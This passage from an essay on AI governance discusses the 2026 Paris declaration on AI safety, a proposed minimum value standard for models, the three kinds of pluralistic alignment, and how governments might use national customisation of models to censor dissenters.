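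The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The declaration was open to new endorsements, and Government.nl's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Both copies call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy adds verification, which a treaty between states racing to develop AI would depend on.

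The most important absentees from the Paris Call are the United States and China, whose race it would have to restrain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that neither country signed, though Bessent took part in the discussions, and that Google and Meta did not sign either. The Paris Call is therefore good evidence that a group of mostly friendly countries and some of the leading American companies can describe common dangers, but weak evidence about what rivals would accept.

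The Paris Call also sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc points out. Its signers commit to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities," which lets each country decide what safety means. China's safety standard lists violations of core socialist values as its first risk. If China signed the Paris Call, its regulator could call a model unsafe for explaining who Liu Xiaobo was, and the word "safety" would then have the same problem as "human control."

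### A fixed floor under every model

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard, built into the models themselves, that no nation's preferences may lower. A model should solve the user's actual problem as competently as possible, but it must be factually accurate, honest and lawful. Usefulness never justifies an exception, so a model that can't help without lying should refuse. It may write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but may not invent a customer testimonial.

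Beyond the shared minimum, they want models to vary. Date formats, languages and degrees of formality should follow local custom. Advice that involves real trade-offs should too, such as how much a grown child should give up for an ageing parent. They would consider career advice that ignores a family's expectations incompetent rather than principled.

One argument for requiring a minimum standard for AI values is that many widely held values are harmful. About 30 percent of adults worldwide believe that parents must use physical punishment to bring up a child properly, and in Iraq and Lebanon fewer than half of people say that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. A model that faithfully reflected such views would help perpetuate them. Some of the evidence cited for this argument is weaker. Roughly nine in ten people in four Arab countries say that getting a job through personal connections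 is common, but many of them may be complaining about it.

Critics might object that the floor is a product of Western thought. Kazeev and Phan admit that they write from within a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be tested by something other than popularity. Researchers can check a model's accuracy against reality, its competence against results such as whether patients recover, and its honesty against the probabilities inside the model. A Chinese and an American engineer could run the same tests and get the same scores.

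The case for shared interests is strongest for accuracy and competence, but it leaves open who decides what the facts are. Engineers can test whether events that a model gives an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time, but someone has to record what happened. A government that controls hospital records controls the death toll against which a model's answers about an epidemic are checked. Some political disagreements would also remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Officials in Beijing and Taipei could agree about who collects taxes and commands the army in Taiwan and still disagree about whether it is a country.

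Whose law AI should follow is a harder question. By lawfulness, Kazeev and Phan mean mainly that rules should be predictable and apply to everyone equally, and that AI should not help people bribe, fabricate evidence or evade courts. They don't want models to obey every statute. But a cruel law can also be predictable. They report that 67 countries criminalize consensual gay sex, and a country could enforce such a law consistently. A developer who wants a model to help a gay student there stay safe has to judge which laws are unjust, and none of the four parts of the floor includes a way to do that.

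More usefully, they separate speech laws that require a model to leave something out from those that require it to state a falsehood. Democracies have the first kind too. European law, for example, lets people have some information about themselves removed from search results. A developer can comply honestly with such a law by reading it as narrowly as possible and disclosing the omission. If the law forbids a notice in the answer itself, the developer can publish a general description of what it has to leave out. If a law requires a false statement, the model should refuse to discuss the subject. If the law also forbids silence, the developer must obey or leave the market. The Chinese standard limits how often a model may refuse, so a developer there could have no honest way to comply.

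Even minimum requirements that everyone accepted would not keep the two states from racing each other. An accurate, competent, honest and lawful system would be very useful to a weapons laboratory. Kazeev and Phan compare their requirements to what Rawls called primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life, including a plan to defeat a rival. Honest systems might help indirectly, because inspectors could learn more from a system that can't lie, but its owner could still order it not to talk to them.

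*Positive Alignment* suggests setting the minimum at the prevention of harm instead, which it calls "justifiable regardless of the values at stake." This is closer to what rival nations share, but how close depends on the harm. The paper lists biological weapons, offensive hacking and misinformation among the harms that developers try to prevent. Nearly every government fears a plague, but many want to hack their rivals and disagree about which statements are misinformation.

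### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Above the minimum, AI systems would have to deal with people who disagree. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to represent or serve several sets of values at once. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. The example of the woman who wants to take a job abroad and leave her 78-year-old father can illustrate them.

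An Overton-pluralistic model gives her the whole range of reasonable answers, explaining why some people would tell her to stay and others would tell her to go and send money. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public treats as acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever viewpoint someone selects, such as that of a devout Confucian or a feminist. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population would.

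Later tests suggest that ordinary models do none of these very well. Leading chatbots often gave only one side of a contested issue, GPT-5.4 changed its answers only slightly when Wedgwood and colleagues assigned it a country, and the models that Pothugunta and Lalor tested understated disagreement within countries. Sorensen and colleagues also reported evidence that the usual post-training can narrow the spread of a model's answers. Developers built the tested models for other purposes, so these tests don't show how well a model designed for pluralism could do.

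Each design has a political problem that better engineering would not solve. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable enough for an Overton-pluralistic model to present, and the range of acceptable opinion about one-party rule is much narrower in Beijing than in Boston. A steerable model serves whoever steers it, which could be the user, her employer or her government. A distributional model would reproduce a population's prejudices in their exact proportions. Kazeev and Phan therefore reject the distributional design for values below their floor, but they accept the Overton-pluralistic design for real trade-offs.

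### Managing disagreement that lasts

Leibo and colleagues go further than most advocates of pluralism. They reject the idea that people's values would converge and treat lasting disagreement as the normal condition of human life. They argue that developers should stop looking for the right values and instead help people who disagree live together, as a city does with zoning laws and noise rules.

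*Positive Alignment* adopts four principles that others proposed. Contextual grounding means that a model behaves according to its setting, so it doesn't tell a joke in a hospital that would suit a comedy club. Community customisation lets the people in a setting change the rules for it. Continual adaptation means that the model adjusts when those rules change. Under polycentric governance, many bodies, such as schools, professions, cities and courts, share authority over AI, and none can impose its values on everyone.

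This suits rival nations in one respect, because neither has to convert the other to its values. But managing a conflict usually requires an institution that both sides respect. Neighbours who quarrel about noise can go to court, while the United States and China have little beyond a new safety channel. The approach also still needs a shared minimum, because a community that customised its model to help build a plague would endanger everyone outside it, and other communities would need a way to stop it.

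### Governments and their own dissenters

If each nation may set its models' values, it will often be the government that sets them. A government could describe its censorship as community customisation and its doctrine as local culture, and foreign companies that respected these "national values" would be helping it against its own citizens. A nationally customised model might tell a Uyghur student that nothing happened to her uncle, or tell a woman whose husband beats her that a good wife is patient. Kazeev and Phan add that a model fitted to a bad system can strengthen it by turning the system's excuses into fluent, authoritative advice.

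Defenders of national control can reply that the alternative is often to let a company in California set the values, and the student didn't choose that company, but her government didn't ask her either. A democracy has a better claim to set the values, though majorities can be cruel to minorities.

A better reply is that community customisation need not stop at the national level. *Positive Alignment* proposes leaving as many decisions as possible to individual users and small communities, and spreading oversight across many centres so that none becomes a chokepoint. The student could then choose a model that answers her question, and a devout family next door could choose one that reflects its faith. This polycentric governance protects dissenters in a way that 190 national models would not, because a single government would control each model.

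Governments that censor will not agree to protect dissenters, so each such protection that diplomats add to the common minimum gives some governments a reason to reject the agreement. A version that every government accepts will protect people from plagues and wars much better than from their own rulers. The overlap would be larger if the parties were people instead of governments, since nearly everyone needs, for example, to be able to find out what happened to a missing relative. But governments would still control the police and the data centres.

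Some modest protections might survive. China already publishes its content rules, so its government might agree to make developers publicly disclose the kinds of information the law makes their models omit. The Uyghur student still would not learn from her chatbot what happened to her uncle, but she would have a reason not to assume he was safe just because it reported nothing bad.
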